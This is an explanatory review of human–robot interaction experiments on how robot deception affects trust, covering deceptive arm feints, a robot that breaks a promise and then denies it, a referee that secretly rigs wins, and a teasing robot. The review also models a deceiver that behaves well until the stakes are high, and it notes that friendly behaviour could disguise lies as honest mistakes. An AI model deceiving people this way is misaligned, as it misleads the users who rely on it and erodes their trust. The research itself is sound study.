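A robot can also deceive without speaking or making a mistake. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) programmed a robot arm to reach for one of two bottles in a way that made people expect it to take the other.

Their method starts from a model of the person watching. In this model, she expects the robot to move efficiently, so she doubts that it is heading for a bottle if its path so far would be a detour on the way there. Let *w* be the effort the robot would have wasted if bottle *G* were its goal. If both bottles seemed equally likely at the start, the probability she now assigns to *G* is proportional to *e* to the power −*w*.

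As a made-up example, suppose the arm has swung left, which wastes 1 unit of effort if it is reaching for the left bottle and 4 units if it is reaching for the right one. The two values are then 0.368 and 0.018, so she should be about 95% sure that it is reaching for the left bottle. A robot reaching for the right bottle can use the same calculation to search for a path that keeps the probability of the right bottle as low as possible for as long as possible.

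Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against the arm. The player had to guess which bottle the arm was reaching for and grab that bottle first, and faster grabs earned higher scores. In two practice rounds the arm moved directly, once to each bottle. In the third round it feinted. Players rated the robot on a seven-point scale before and after the feint.

Participants' ratings of the robot's trustworthiness fell (*t* = −3.42, p < .01), and their ratings of its skill as an opponent rose (*t* = 4.60, p < .001). They also rated it more engaging, but that result was not significant after correcting for testing four ratings. Their ratings of its intelligence rose by 0.75 points, which was not significant.

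Seven players thought the robot had deceived them on purpose, and five did not. Of those five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three attributed it to the mechanics of the arm, for example that the robot "had to stretch its arm out". The ratings seemed to change more among the seven who thought the deception was deliberate, but Dragan and colleagues rightly call this very preliminary because the groups were so small.

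Some of the players' comments show why it is odd to ask about trust in this game. One player saw the feint as deliberate but trusted the robot no less, because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had kept to the rules but said they now knew it could trick them. A tennis player might say the same of an opponent with a good drop shot and still trust him off the court. The drop in trust in this experiment may have been a drop in the players' confidence that they could predict the robot, which is only part of what trust usually means.

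Ali Ayub, Aldo Morales and Amit Banerjee (2021) found a similar result with a larger group. Esposito and colleagues report that 60 people aged 18 to 25 played a game in which a robot used the kinds of misleading paths Dragan's team had described. The robot might exaggerate its movement towards the wrong target, switch between the targets, or stay midway between them until late. Players rated the deceptive robot as more intelligent and more entertaining, but their trust in it was significantly low. Some of the statistical tests compared a group's average with a fixed value rather than with another group, so "low" may not always mean lower than for an honest robot.

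People's opinion of a robot's ability therefore does not always move in the same direction as their trust. Their opinion of its ability rose in Ayub's experiment, did not change significantly in Wijnen's, and was lower among people whom the lamp-like Advisor misled about the ace. This may depend on what the deception looks like. A feint shows skill because it is visibly harder to perform than a direct reach, but a robot can give a wrong tip whether or not it knows where the card is.

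### Which kind of deception does most damage

*It Is the Way You Lie* (Rossi, Falcone and Rossi, 2024) compared Danaher's three types of deception in a game where a robot assisted the player, using responses from 63 people. Superficial state deception, in which a robot shows a state it does not have, harmed trust and the general impression of the robot more than the other two types did.

This differs from what the philosophy and the earlier evidence would suggest. Danaher doubts that superficial state deception usually counts as deception. In the written stories by Rosero and colleagues, readers disapproved by far the most of the secret recording, a case of hidden state deception. But those readers learned about the camera from the text, while someone playing a game may never discover what a robot conceals, even though they can see a pretended feeling the whole time. Hiding something in a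 game is also less objectionable than secretly filming a guest in a rented house.

The result also seems to conflict with the exercise coach study, in which a robot gained credibility by saying it was pleased to meet people. The findings can both be true, because the game compared false displays of feeling with other deceptions, such as wrong hints, while the coach study compared them with a robot that showed no feelings. A single game is not enough evidence to rank the three types of deception.

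### What people say and what they do

Two of the experiments measured both opinions and behaviour, and the results were consistent. In one, players with the deceptive helper rated it lower and took less of its advice. In the other, people whom a robot had wrongly blamed rated it lower and gave it fewer tokens. But the two experiments had only 51 participants in total, and in each, something other than distrust could have caused the behaviour.

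Most of the other experiments ended too soon to allow the comparison. In the driving study, people learned of the lie only after the drive, so nobody had to decide whether to follow the robot's advice again.

The card game with the two lamps had the same limitation. Heimann Saadon and colleagues did not give participants a trust questionnaire, so the evidence about trust comes from interviews. One woman who lost her coins said she probably would not trust robots "right off the bat" in future. A man who lost his in the same way expected to trust robots more, and mentioned natural disasters as a suitable use for them.

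People's behaviour during the game shows only how much they relied on the Advisor before it misled them. Only one participant in each group went against its recommendation to test it. Nearly everyone else followed it round after round, which is reasonable when an adviser has not yet been wrong. An eleventh round would have shown how many would follow it again, and another with a new robot would have shown whether people who said they had become warier of robots in general acted that way.

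People's stated trust in a robot may not match their willingness to follow its advice. They lose nothing by calling it untrustworthy, and doing so may be satisfying just after they have lost all their chocolate coins. But if its advice is usually good, they will do worse by ignoring it. A person could sincerely call the Advisor a cheat and still follow it, having noticed that it was right nine times out of ten and that a blind guess would be right one time in three.

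### Repeated deception

People may also react differently to a robot that deceives them repeatedly. Dragan and colleagues looked at this in a separate online experiment with 51 people. Each person watched six animations of a simple robot moving towards one of two goals. When the animation paused halfway, the person guessed the goal and then saw where the robot went.

For one group, the robot always exaggerated its movement towards the wrong goal. For another, it kept to an ambiguous path. For the third, it deceived people the first time and then chose with equal probability between misleading them and showing them the true goal.

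The equal odds come from game theory. Suppose the robot misleads with probability *q*, and the person gains 1 point for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. If she always believes the movement, she can expect (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q* points per round. If she always guesses the opposite, she can expect 2*q* − 1. Whenever *q* differs from one half, she can expect to win points from the robot with one of these policies. When *q* is one half, she can expect zero points whatever she does.

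The exaggerated movement fooled everyone in the first round, but it was much less effective by the sixth because people had learned to expect the opposite of what it suggested. The robot with the mixed strategy fooled people most often overall. It misled them in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and was honest in rounds 3 and 5. In the last round, people still tended to believe what its movement suggested, even though it had deceived them in three of the previous five.

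If belief is a form of trust, a robot can keep people's trust by being honest some of the time. This seems to conflict with the memory game, in which players took less advice from a robot that was right 80% of the time. But those players could rely on their own memory, while the people watching the animations had only the robot's movement to judge by. The people watching the animations also had little to lose by guessing wrong. Dragan and colleagues did not ask them how much they trusted the robot, so some may have followed the movement even though they thought it was a poor guide.

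The order of honest and dishonest refereeing also matters. Esposito and colleagues report that in the whack-a-mole experiment by Vázquez and colleagues, trust fell when the robot referee was honest first and then secretly shared out the wins, and rose when the order was reversed. Suspicion increased after the change from honest to dishonest refereeing but did not decrease after the opposite change.

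Players had trouble saying which kind of refereeing they were getting, so it is surprising that the order affected them. They may have noticed, without working out why, that results no longer matched what they saw. If people judge a robot against what it has led them to expect, trust will tend to fall more in experiments that begin with honest rounds than in those where the robot misleads people from the start. Dragan's arm, for example, gave players two honest rounds before its feint, and the lamp-like Advisor gave nine good tips before its bad one.

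*ToP-ToM* (2023) concerns a robot that helps one person compete against another. The paper warns that if the robot is rewarded only for the team's results, it may resort to reverse psychology, and that its partner's trust will collapse when she finds out. Most of these experiments found a loss of trust but not a collapse. They recorded lower ratings, fewer tokens and less advice taken, but many people went on using what the robot told them.

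These studies also don't show how long the damage lasts. Esposito and colleagues call for research on the long-term effects of deception. The two studies in their review that followed older people's relations with an emotionally expressive robot over time had 14 participants each and examined attachment, not recovery from a lie. A person annoyed with a robot may forgive it within days, or may tell family members not to buy one.

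### Students, games and small losses

These studies all roughly agree, which is some reason to believe their results, since the robots, tasks and measures were so different. They are much less useful for estimating how much trust a deceptive robot would lose outside a laboratory.

Small groups are part of the problem. An experiment that compares 12 people's ratings before and after an event is likely to detect a change only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Smaller effects usually go undetected, and those that are detected tend to be overestimated, because only an extreme result reaches statistical significance. Esposito and colleagues think researchers may also be less likely to publish experiments that found no effect. If so, published studies will make deception look more damaging than it is. Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of the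 evidence as low to moderate.

The participants were also not typical of the general population. Many of the studies took place at universities, and most studies with an uneven gender mix had more men than women. Too few studies reported ethnicity for the reviewers to compare cultures.

People probably lose less trust in a robot when it deceives them in a game. Bluffing is part of many games, and a player who falls for a feint loses little more than the round. In a doctoral thesis on robots in the home, Rossi found that people lost more trust when a robot's error was more serious, and that errors with severe consequences affected trust strongly. Those robots made errors and did not lie, but the size of the harm probably matters for lies too. A false statement about a dose of medicine should reduce trust more than one about a picture of a tiger.

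The experiments also lag behind the robots that people may soon meet. Esposito and colleagues reviewed only studies of robots with bodies, which excluded language models without them, and the newest study they included is from 2023. The live experiment by Heimann Saadon and colleagues is from 2025, but its robots could not speak. A robot that holds a conversation gives people more to judge it by, because they can ask why it gave a wrong answer, and its reply may be a convincing reason or another lie.

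IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* describes research in which conversational mistakes by expressive robots aroused more suspicion and lowered trust more than mistakes by robots that showed no emotion. People seemed to treat the expressive robot's mistake as bad manners rather than a malfunction. If so, a lively, talkative robot may lose some trust without deceiving anybody, and experiments on lying need to measure that loss separately.

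Few of the experiments separated the effect of deception from the effect of poor performance. In several of them, the robot that deceived people was also worse at its job than the robot it was compared with. The memory-game helper gave wrong hints to only one of two groups, and no third group had a robot that was wrong equally often because of, say, a faulty camera. The robot that blamed its partner had just made a mistake. Unreliability alone could explain some or all of the lost trust in these cases. Dragan's robot arm is an exception, because it was moving exactly as its programmers intended when it feinted. Trust in it still fell, but only 12 people played against it, and three of them thought it moved that way because of how its joints worked.

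## Does trust fall because of the intent, or because the robot was wrong?

A robot that deceives people usually gives them false information, so they may stop trusting it simply because it was wrong. Neither the memory game nor the card game with the two lamps could rule this out.

If people react only to wrong information, a robot that lies once a year will lose no more trust than one with an occasional fault, and engineers can protect trust by making robots more accurate. If people also react to the intent, a single lie could reduce trust more than many honest errors, and greater accuracy might not restore it.

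### Keeping the harm the same

To separate the two, researchers need to keep the false statement or the harm the same and change only whether the robot seems to have meant it. In the cup game, two groups of players would hear the robot name the wrong cup in the same words and in the same round, and every player would lose 20 euros. The researchers would then tell one group that glare had blinded the camera, and the other that the robot had seen the money and named the wrong cup to score a point. A third group, whose robot named the right cup, would provide a baseline. The difference in trust between the baseline and glare groups would show the effect of the error, and any further drop in the group told that the robot did it to score a point would show the effect of intent. Players don't always believe what researchers tell them, so the researchers would also have to ask whether they thought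 the robot had meant to mislead them.

Researchers can more easily mislead everyone in the same way, ask who thought the robot did it on purpose, and check whether those people trust it less, as Dragan's team did with the feinting robot arm. But a link found this way is weaker evidence that perceived intent reduces trust, because the distrust may come first. Someone who was already wary of robots, or who is angry about losing the game, may give the robot low ratings and also assume it misled them on purpose. Perceived intent and distrust would then be correlated even if seeing intent had no effect on trust. Assigning the explanations at random avoids this problem, because each group should contain about the same number of suspicious people.

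### How suspicion can magnify one error

Perceived intent could matter simply because it helps people predict what a robot will do next. In a hypothetical example, a user takes tips from a robot adviser. She thinks it is 90% likely to be honest and 10% likely to be a deceiver that behaves well until it has something to gain.

| | Honest adviser | Deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial belief | 90% | 10% |
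| Chance of a wrong tip when the stakes are low | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a wrong tip when the stakes are high | 10% | 80% |

Before she has received any tips, the chance that a high-stakes tip will be wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, so she expects such tips to be right 83% of the time. The deceiver accounts for 0.08 of that 0.17, so when one turns out to be wrong, the probability that she is dealing with a deceiver rises from 10% to 0.08 ÷ 0.17, or 47%. The chance that the next high-stakes tip will be wrong is now 0.53 × 0.1 + 0.47 × 0.8 = 0.43, so one error has lowered the accuracy she expects from 83% to 57%.

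Neither figure would have changed if the wrong tip had come when the stakes were low. Both kinds of adviser are wrong equally often then, so the error would not be evidence of which kind she has.

A good tip raises trust in the adviser much less than a bad tip lowers it. If the first high-stakes tip had been right, the probability that the adviser was a deceiver would have dropped to about 2%, and the accuracy she expected from it would have risen only from 83% to 88%. This fits the finding that people give more weight to bad evidence about integrity than to good evidence.

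However, the calculation doesn't depend on the adviser's intent. The numbers would be the same if the second column described a robot whose camera fails whenever the stakes are high. Under this model, a reasonable person might lose more trust after an error that looks deliberate, but only because she expects more errors.

The model leaves out anger at betrayal. After the bad tip, two correct high-stakes tips in a row would lower the probability that the robot is a deceiver to 4%, less than at the start. A person who felt betrayed might not forgive so quickly, and might ignore advice she expected to be right or give up money to punish the robot. The model also gives the deceiver a fixed error rate, but a cleverer one would give a few good tips to regain her trust.

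### Predicting a robot from its aims

There is some evidence that people use a robot's apparent aims to predict what it will do. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), 400 people recruited online chose whether to let a simulated drone decide where to fly or give up points to control it themselves. Half believed they were working with a robot, and half with another person. The researchers varied how well the drone coped with bad weather and how readily it took risks for a larger reward.

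Participants watched the drone search for targets, then decided whether to trust it with mapping and fire-fighting. They applied what they had learned selectively. Their ratings of its capability changed less when it switched to mapping, which needed the same skill as searching, than to fire-fighting. Their ratings of its attitude to risk changed less when it switched to fire-fighting, where it again had to choose between safe and risky options.

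In the robot group, capability and intention ratings both predicted trust. On scales from 0 to 100, trust was about 4 points higher when the capability rating was 10 points higher, and about 2 points higher for the same difference in the intention rating. People's decisions about handing over control also depended on whether the drone seemed to share their preferences. Those who favoured the risky option were more likely to delegate to a drone they thought took risks, and cautious people were less likely to.

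But Xie and colleagues used "intention" to mean an appetite for risk, which is very different from wanting to deceive. The link between the ratings is also a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the drone's behaviour but not people's opinions of it. Someone who already trusted the drone may have rated everything about it generously.

### The robot that broke its promise

Sebo and colleagues kept the harm the same and changed what the robot said about it. They recruited 82 people aged 18 to 32 from Yale University and the surrounding town to play a shooting game on tablets against Echo, a NAO robot. Each player fired at asteroids for ten one-minute rounds and occasionally received a power-up, which could either score points for every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds.

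Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the player, but it did so during the round. It told half the players, "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" and the others, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. The players received their own power-ups in rounds 4, 6 and 9, and the researchers recorded whether they used them to immobilise Echo.

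| Echo's reaction | After the round | Players | Immobilised Echo in round 4 | Trust (1 to 7) | "Echo lied to me" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button | Apology | 21 | 14.3% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| Wrong button | Denial | 21 | 28.6% | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Gloating | Apology | 20 | 30.0% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Gloating | Denial | 20 | 60.0% | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

The two approximate values are calculated from the other published averages.

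Gloating roughly doubled retaliation, from 21.4% of players to 45.0% (p = .026). Similarly, 43.9% of players retaliated after a denial, compared with 22.0% after an apology (p = .028). Players lost points by retaliating, because immobilising Echo earned them only about 58 points on average, while the other power-up earned about 90. Some players said they wanted revenge, and one wrote of wanting "to get Echo back for lying to me". The calculation about the adviser doesn't explain this, since a player who merely expected more trouble from Echo would have had little reason to give up about 30 points.

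The effect of gloating did not last. In rounds 6 and 9 combined, players who had heard Echo gloat immobilised it in about 19% of their choices, compared with about 21% for players who had heard the excuse (both figures are also calculated from the published percentages). By round 9, players had seen Echo receive another power-up and use it harmlessly.

The trust scores, which players gave after the game, are less clear. Among players who received an apology, those who had heard the wrong-button excuse trusted Echo more than those who had heard it gloat (p = .042). Among players who received a denial, those who had heard the excuse trusted it less, but the difference was not significant. Averaged over apologies and denials, trust was about 3.1 after the excuse and 3.0 after the gloating, so apparent intent made almost no difference overall.

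This may be because the denials made the comparison unfair. A robot that says it hit the wrong button and then says it never pressed the button has contradicted itself, so its error no longer looks honest. Comparing the apologies is fairer, and that result favours the view that intent matters. But even the apologies differed, with one blaming a wrong button and the other admitting to a broken promise. Gloating is also rude, and people may rate a robot lower for rudeness whatever they think it intended.

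The experiment builds on an earlier one by Kim and colleagues (2004) on trust between people. As Sebo and colleagues describe it, participants played a hiring manager and watched videos of an accountant's job interview. The accountant was accused of misfiling taxes, either through ignorance or on purpose, and either apologised or denied it. Participants did not make the accusation themselves or see a tax return. They trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial if the accusation was of ignorance, and more after a denial if it was of dishonesty.

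Echo's trust scores follow a broadly similar pattern, although the advantage of denial after gloating was not significant. But the situations differ, because a job candidate who denies an old accusation may be innocent, whereas Echo's opponents had just seen their own spaceships stop.

Sebo and colleagues didn't ask whether players thought Echo had immobilised them on purpose. They did ask how much players agreed that "Echo lied to me", but this is a poor measure of perceived intent. Players agreed fairly strongly even when Echo had said it pressed the wrong button and apologised. They may have disbelieved the excuse, or they may call any broken promise a lie. Players who heard Echo gloat and then deny everything agreed less than those who heard it gloat and then apologise, even though the denial was another false statement.

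Players who agreed more strongly that Echo had lied trusted it less (*r* = −0.56). Distrust could itself lead players to say Echo had lied, and another result suggests that this may partly explain the correlation. Twenty players said they had made Echo a promise in return. They gave it higher trust scores than the other players did, and 90% of them never immobilised it, compared with 51.6% of the others. Sebo and colleagues suggest that these players may have been trusting people to begin with. If so, they may also have been slower to call Echo a liar.

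### An explosion with two explanations

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far, reported in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. They sent 44 students on two virtual military missions, behind a partner who was supposed to detect explosives and lead them safely past. Half the students followed a four-legged robot, and the other half followed a human soldier. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, doing no damage but meant to startle them.

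After one explosion, the partner said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, though it knew this had exposed the student to danger. Each student heard both explanations, in varying order, and rated the partner on the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust. The table gives the average ratings of the robot.

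| Quality (1 to 5) | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Weak sensor | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Ability | Faster route | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Benevolence | Weak sensor | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Faster route | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Faster route | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

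The last two columns of this table separate the effects of outcome and intent better than anything in the earlier experiments. Right after the explosion, students did not know why it had happened, and their ratings were almost the same on both missions. Ratings of all three qualities, including benevolence and integrity, had already dropped. People evidently think less of a robot's goodwill when something bad happens, even without any sign that it meant harm. A fall in moral trust after a wrong tip is therefore poor evidence that anyone thought the robot had lied.

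When the robot then blamed its sensor, its benevolence and integrity ratings returned to about where they had been before the explosion. When it said it had chosen the risky route, integrity stayed low and benevolence fell further. By the end, the two robots were rated equally for ability, but the one that said it had chosen the route was 1.1 points lower on benevolence and 0.7 lower on integrity. The human partner's ratings followed much the same pattern, and the difference between the explanations was statistically significant across all 44 students (p < .001).

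It is a little surprising that perceived ability recovered at all after a robot admitted that it could not detect the explosive. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than their partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Kox and colleagues note that the robot also admitted failure in this explanation ("I failed to advise you correctly"), which may have worked as an apology. The robot that chose the faster route admitted no failure. Some of the gap may therefore reflect whether the robot seemed to apologize.

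The robot put the mission ahead of the student's safety, then told the truth about it, so the choice was not a deception. Kox and colleagues wanted a realistic conflict of aims because they think greed and malice are unlikely motives for a robot. A self-serving lie might well lower perceived benevolence even more than this candid, defensible choice did, but that is a guess.

The students also rated whether they would take the partner on another mission. Those with the robot averaged 3.2 out of 5 after the sensor explanation and 2.5 after the choice explanation, but the effect of the explanation was not significant across the whole sample. With only one question and 44 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It is therefore unclear whether people would refuse to work with a robot they consider uncaring or just give it a lower score.

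### Selfish robots and clumsy ones

The search game that Khavas and colleagues planned comes closer to self-serving behaviour, because the selfish robot and the clumsy one harm the team equally, but only the selfish one benefits. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) explains how the game measures trust. In each of ten rounds, before seeing what the robot collected, the player decides whether to add its score to the team's. The player then sees the result and can use it to decide in the next round.

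This is a clever measure because a player who cared only about the team's points would have the same reason to reject either robot. If players rejected the selfish robot more often than the clumsy one after the same losses, the losses alone couldn't explain the difference. Players might expect the clumsy robot to improve but the selfish one to stay selfish, or they might not want to cooperate with a robot that takes advantage of them.

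About 100 people played the game online. Trivedi and colleagues report that preliminary results indicate a significant effect of the moral violation on trust, but they give no figures. They were also building a more realistic version set in an office, in which the robot collects fires, fire extinguishers or "life potions". One reason was that players of the original had to memorise what each coloured shape was worth. A player who forgets that pink triangles benefit the robot will not notice that it is being selfish.

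A later online experiment, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), has a clearer result. People worked on a task with a robot that repeatedly let them down, through either poor performance or a moral violation. Moral violations reduced moral trust and willingness to work with the robot again more than poor performance did. The first finding nearly follows from the definition of moral trust. The second is more useful, because people could also have had good reason to avoid a partner that kept failing at its job.

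### Errors without any sign of malice

People also lose trust in robots that make innocent mistakes, so intent can't be the whole explanation. In Rossi, Andriella and colleagues' *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People’s Trust*, 123 visitors to a fantasy festival in Barcelona played a guessing game with a robot about when books were published. An actor posing as another player gave the robot a false hint. In some versions the robot detected the lie, and in some it gave a wrong date.

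The robot's errors reduced trust without noticeably raising suspicion that it had lied. Giving a wrong date lowered its reliability rating by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, but didn't significantly change how many people thought it had lied to them (27% overall). The question about lying was an imperfect check, because at the end of the game the robot told every player that their own answer was wrong, even if it was right. Some players who had guessed correctly said afterwards that they felt deceived and resented it.

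Noticing the actor's lie raised the robot's reliability rating by about 0.8 points, but this only partly offset the effect of an error. The robot that noticed the lie but made an error averaged 3.75, while the flawless robot that did not notice averaged 4.50. These averages contradict Rossi and colleagues' conclusion that a robot that noticed the lie seemed more reliable, even when it made errors, than a flawless robot that did not.

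People trust a robot more when it can understand what others believe, even though it needs this ability to deceive them. Mou, Ruocco and colleagues (2021), in *When Would You Trust a Robot?*, found something similar in an experiment with 29 usable participants. People who had watched a video of a robot correctly working out another person's false belief later accepted its corrections 45% of the time, against 31% for people who had watched it fail. The published p value of .047 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .10. Perhaps people see the ability to understand others' beliefs as a sign of intelligence, as long as nothing suggests that the robot will use it against them.

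A robot's awareness of its own mistakes has a similar effect. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that placed some of the pieces. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. It then carried on as if nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the exact problem and fixed any misplaced or dropped piece.

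The most useful comparison is between the oblivious robot and the one that only suspected a problem, because neither corrected its error. People trusted the second robot significantly more after it misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, though not after it froze, so the outcome alone did not determine their trust. But Tabatabaei and colleagues asked only whether the robot was reliable, consistent, competent and skilled, and they warned participants beforehand that it might make minor errors. Participants therefore had little reason to think about its motives. The robot also apologised when it mentioned a possible problem, so the higher trust may have come from the apology as well as the robot's apparent awareness.

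The point at which a robot knows its answer is wrong probably matters a great deal. A robot that realises this afterwards seems competent, while one that knew when it answered is a liar.

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) looked at apparent goodwill more directly in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*. Eighty students took turns with a robot dog searching an outdoor area for cubes that would help them crack a code. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed to. It also either kept its distance and ignored the student, or followed her, dancing when she succeeded and hanging its head when she didn't.

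When the dog was bad at searching, students reported about as much confidence in it as in the competent dogs if it was attentive, but much less if it was aloof. One student said of the attentive dog, "It was trying its best." In a later reasoning test, students also copied more of the attentive dog's wrong answers than the aloof dog's, though this difference was only just significant (p = .05).

Good intentions seem to excuse a bad result here, the reverse of betrayal. The result doesn't prove this, because some students took the dog's social skill as a sign of advanced technology, and so perhaps of ability. Manor and colleagues present the result as a way for designers to preserve trust in robots that are still learning. It is also concerning, because the students who liked the dog were following wrong advice. A deceptive robot could use the same friendly behaviour to pass off its lies as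 honest mistakes.

### Intentions or outcomes

Kox and colleagues describe work by Hidalgo and colleagues, who concluded from a series of experiments that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In one dilemma they discuss, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Participants blamed humans for pulling the lever and robots for not pulling it, as if they expected robots to minimize deaths.

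The explosion experiment contradicts this, because students weighed the robot's intentions as heavily as the soldier's. However, both partners were animated figures on a screen, and the soldier scored only 2.7 out of 5 for human likeness. A physical robot beside a real person might have produced a larger difference. In Xie's study, participants reported more trust when they believed a person was choosing the drone's route, but they were not significantly more likely to let that person choose.

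The evidence suggests that outcomes and intent affect different parts of trust. A bad outcome is enough to lower both performance trust and moral trust, though performance trust drops more. Whether moral trust then recovers seems to depend on what people learn about why it happened. In the explosion experiment, the robot's ability rating ended up the same whether it had made an error or a choice, but its benevolence rating differed by more than a point on a five-point scale. Researchers who measure only reliability or competence will therefore tend to find that people react to outcomes, because they leave out the ratings that intent affects most.

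It is less clear that intent changes what people do. Echo's gloating made players more likely to retaliate, even though this left them somewhat worse off, but only at the first opportunity. The students on the virtual missions thought the robot that took the risk cared less about them, but they were not clearly less willing to work with it again. Participants in the online experiment with repeated moral violations did say they were less willing to collaborate, but they may not behave that way.

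All of these experiments also used something other than a lie to suggest bad intent, such as a broken promise, a risky decision or a selfish choice. A lie might do more lasting damage because it gives people a reason to doubt whatever the robot tells them next. The robot that blamed its weak sensor recovered its moral ratings because students believed it. If they had already caught it lying, they might have thought the same explanation was another lie.

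## When does deception leave trust unharmed or even raise it?

People don't always turn against someone who deliberately misleads them. They may never notice the deception, or they may think it was meant kindly, as when a friend praises a bad haircut. The setting may also allow deception, as poker allows bluffing.

When a robot deceives someone and keeps her trust, the reason she still trusts it affects what will happen when she learns the truth. If she hadn't noticed the deception, her trust should fall when she finds out. If she thought the robot meant well, her trust should last unless she comes to suspect that the deception served somebody else. If the setting allowed deception, she should still trust the robot elsewhere, much as a poker player will lend money to a friend who has just bluffed him.

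### Teasing and feints

Sellers of Turkish ice cream hold out a cone on a long rod and pull it away when the customer reaches for it, often several times, before handing it over. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that does the same with an imitation cone. A sensor tracked the person's hand, and the arm dodged it with five tricks, such as bouncing the cone sideways or sweeping it in a wide arc. Magnets held the 55-centimetre rod to the arm so that it would come off if it hit anyone.

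The researchers analysed ratings from 90 people, whose average age was 28. Each person tried to take the cone from the robot once with the tricks and once without, in random order. Nobody told the participants to expect teasing, and some never got hold of the cone when the robot teased them. After each handover, participants completed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust and rated how much they enjoyed the interaction, how safe they felt and how deceptive the robot was.

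The effect sizes in the table are partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in a rating that the type of handover explains, after setting aside each person's general tendency to give high or low scores. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

| Rating | Change when the robot teased | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptiveness | Higher | 0.52 |
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
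| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Robot's transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| Participant's own competence | Lower | 0.62 |

People recognised the deception and enjoyed it because the setting was playful, but they still trusted the robot less. Similarly, players thought the robot arm that feinted between two bottles was a more skilful opponent but less trustworthy.

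In Kim and colleagues' study, the robot's competence rating rose while its reliability rating fell. This is understandable, because keeping a cone away from someone's hand takes skill, but people wouldn't rely on a robot that does this to hand them things. Combining the study's five trust ratings into one score would have shown a loss of trust and hidden the gain in competence. Separate scores for performance trust and moral trust would have hidden it too, because competence and reliability both belong to performance trust.

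Scores on this questionnaire usually rise and fall together, so the gain in competence alongside the drop in reliability also suggests that people weren't marking the robot down on everything out of annoyance. The evidence for the gain is fairly weak, though. In standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistics), it was about a quarter of the size of the drop in reliability, and it wasn't significant in any of the three groups that saw a short, medium or long version of the tricks.

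The reliability rating was almost certain to drop, because two of the four words that make it up are "predictable" and "consistent", and the researchers designed the tricks to be hard to predict. The lower ratings for benevolence and ethics are more surprising. People may have found the teasing slightly unkind, or a robot swinging a rod near their hands may have alarmed them. Kim and colleagues didn't test a robot that waved the cone about without pretending to offer it, or one that kept missing the person's hand because of a fault, so the movement or the delay could account for some of the lost trust.

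The longest version of the teasing lasted four times as long as the shortest, but no rating differed significantly between them. People who saw the longest version said they would pay an average of $9.87 for an ice cream from the teasing robot and $4.59 for one from the straightforward robot. The other two groups showed no significant difference in what they would pay for each, and individual answers varied widely, so this is weak evidence that people value being teased. Nobody asked participants whether they would trust the robot with another job, which would have tested whether their distrust was limited to the game.

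Other games show that people can enjoy a robot's tricks without trusting it. In *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, de Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues describe a game people played against a mobile robot that made deceptive moves. According to Esposito and colleagues, the 78 players found the robot more amusing when it deceived them and were more likely to think it wanted to win, but the experiment did not measure trust. The students who played rock-paper-scissors against Nico found the robot more engaging when it cheated than when it played fairly, but they judged its character more harshly when it changed its hand.

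### Deception that people may not notice

The referee in the whack-a-mole experiment was meant to deceive players without their noticing. In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*, Vazquez, May and colleagues (2011) tried to make people play longer and with more interest by evening out the wins. They relied on the common belief that robots perceive things better than people do. To keep the false verdicts believable, the robot chose the winner only from players who had hit the target within half a second, or within a full second in a looser version.

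Players found the balanced game about as motivating as the honest one. Although they could hardly tell the two apart, their trust fell when the deception began and rose when it stopped. Both changes are consistent with players trusting the referee more when it was honest, whichever mode came first, so the rise is not a case of deception increasing trust. The experiment had only 24 students, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that deception can reduce trust somewhat even if people can't identify it.

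The researchers then told the players that the robot referee had lied to balance the game. Some liked the idea, while others lost interest, mostly because they thought it unfair. Players who believed they had slow reactions found the balancing more appealing, probably because it gave them wins they would otherwise have missed. According to Esposito and colleagues, learning about the lies did not make players less willing to play again. Players also accepted lying by this referee more readily than lying by robots in general.

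These reactions support the idea that the setting can make deception acceptable, and perhaps also that people excuse deception that helps them. But a player may want another round of whack-a-mole without believing the referee's next verdict. Nobody seems to have measured whether players still trusted the referee after the explanation.

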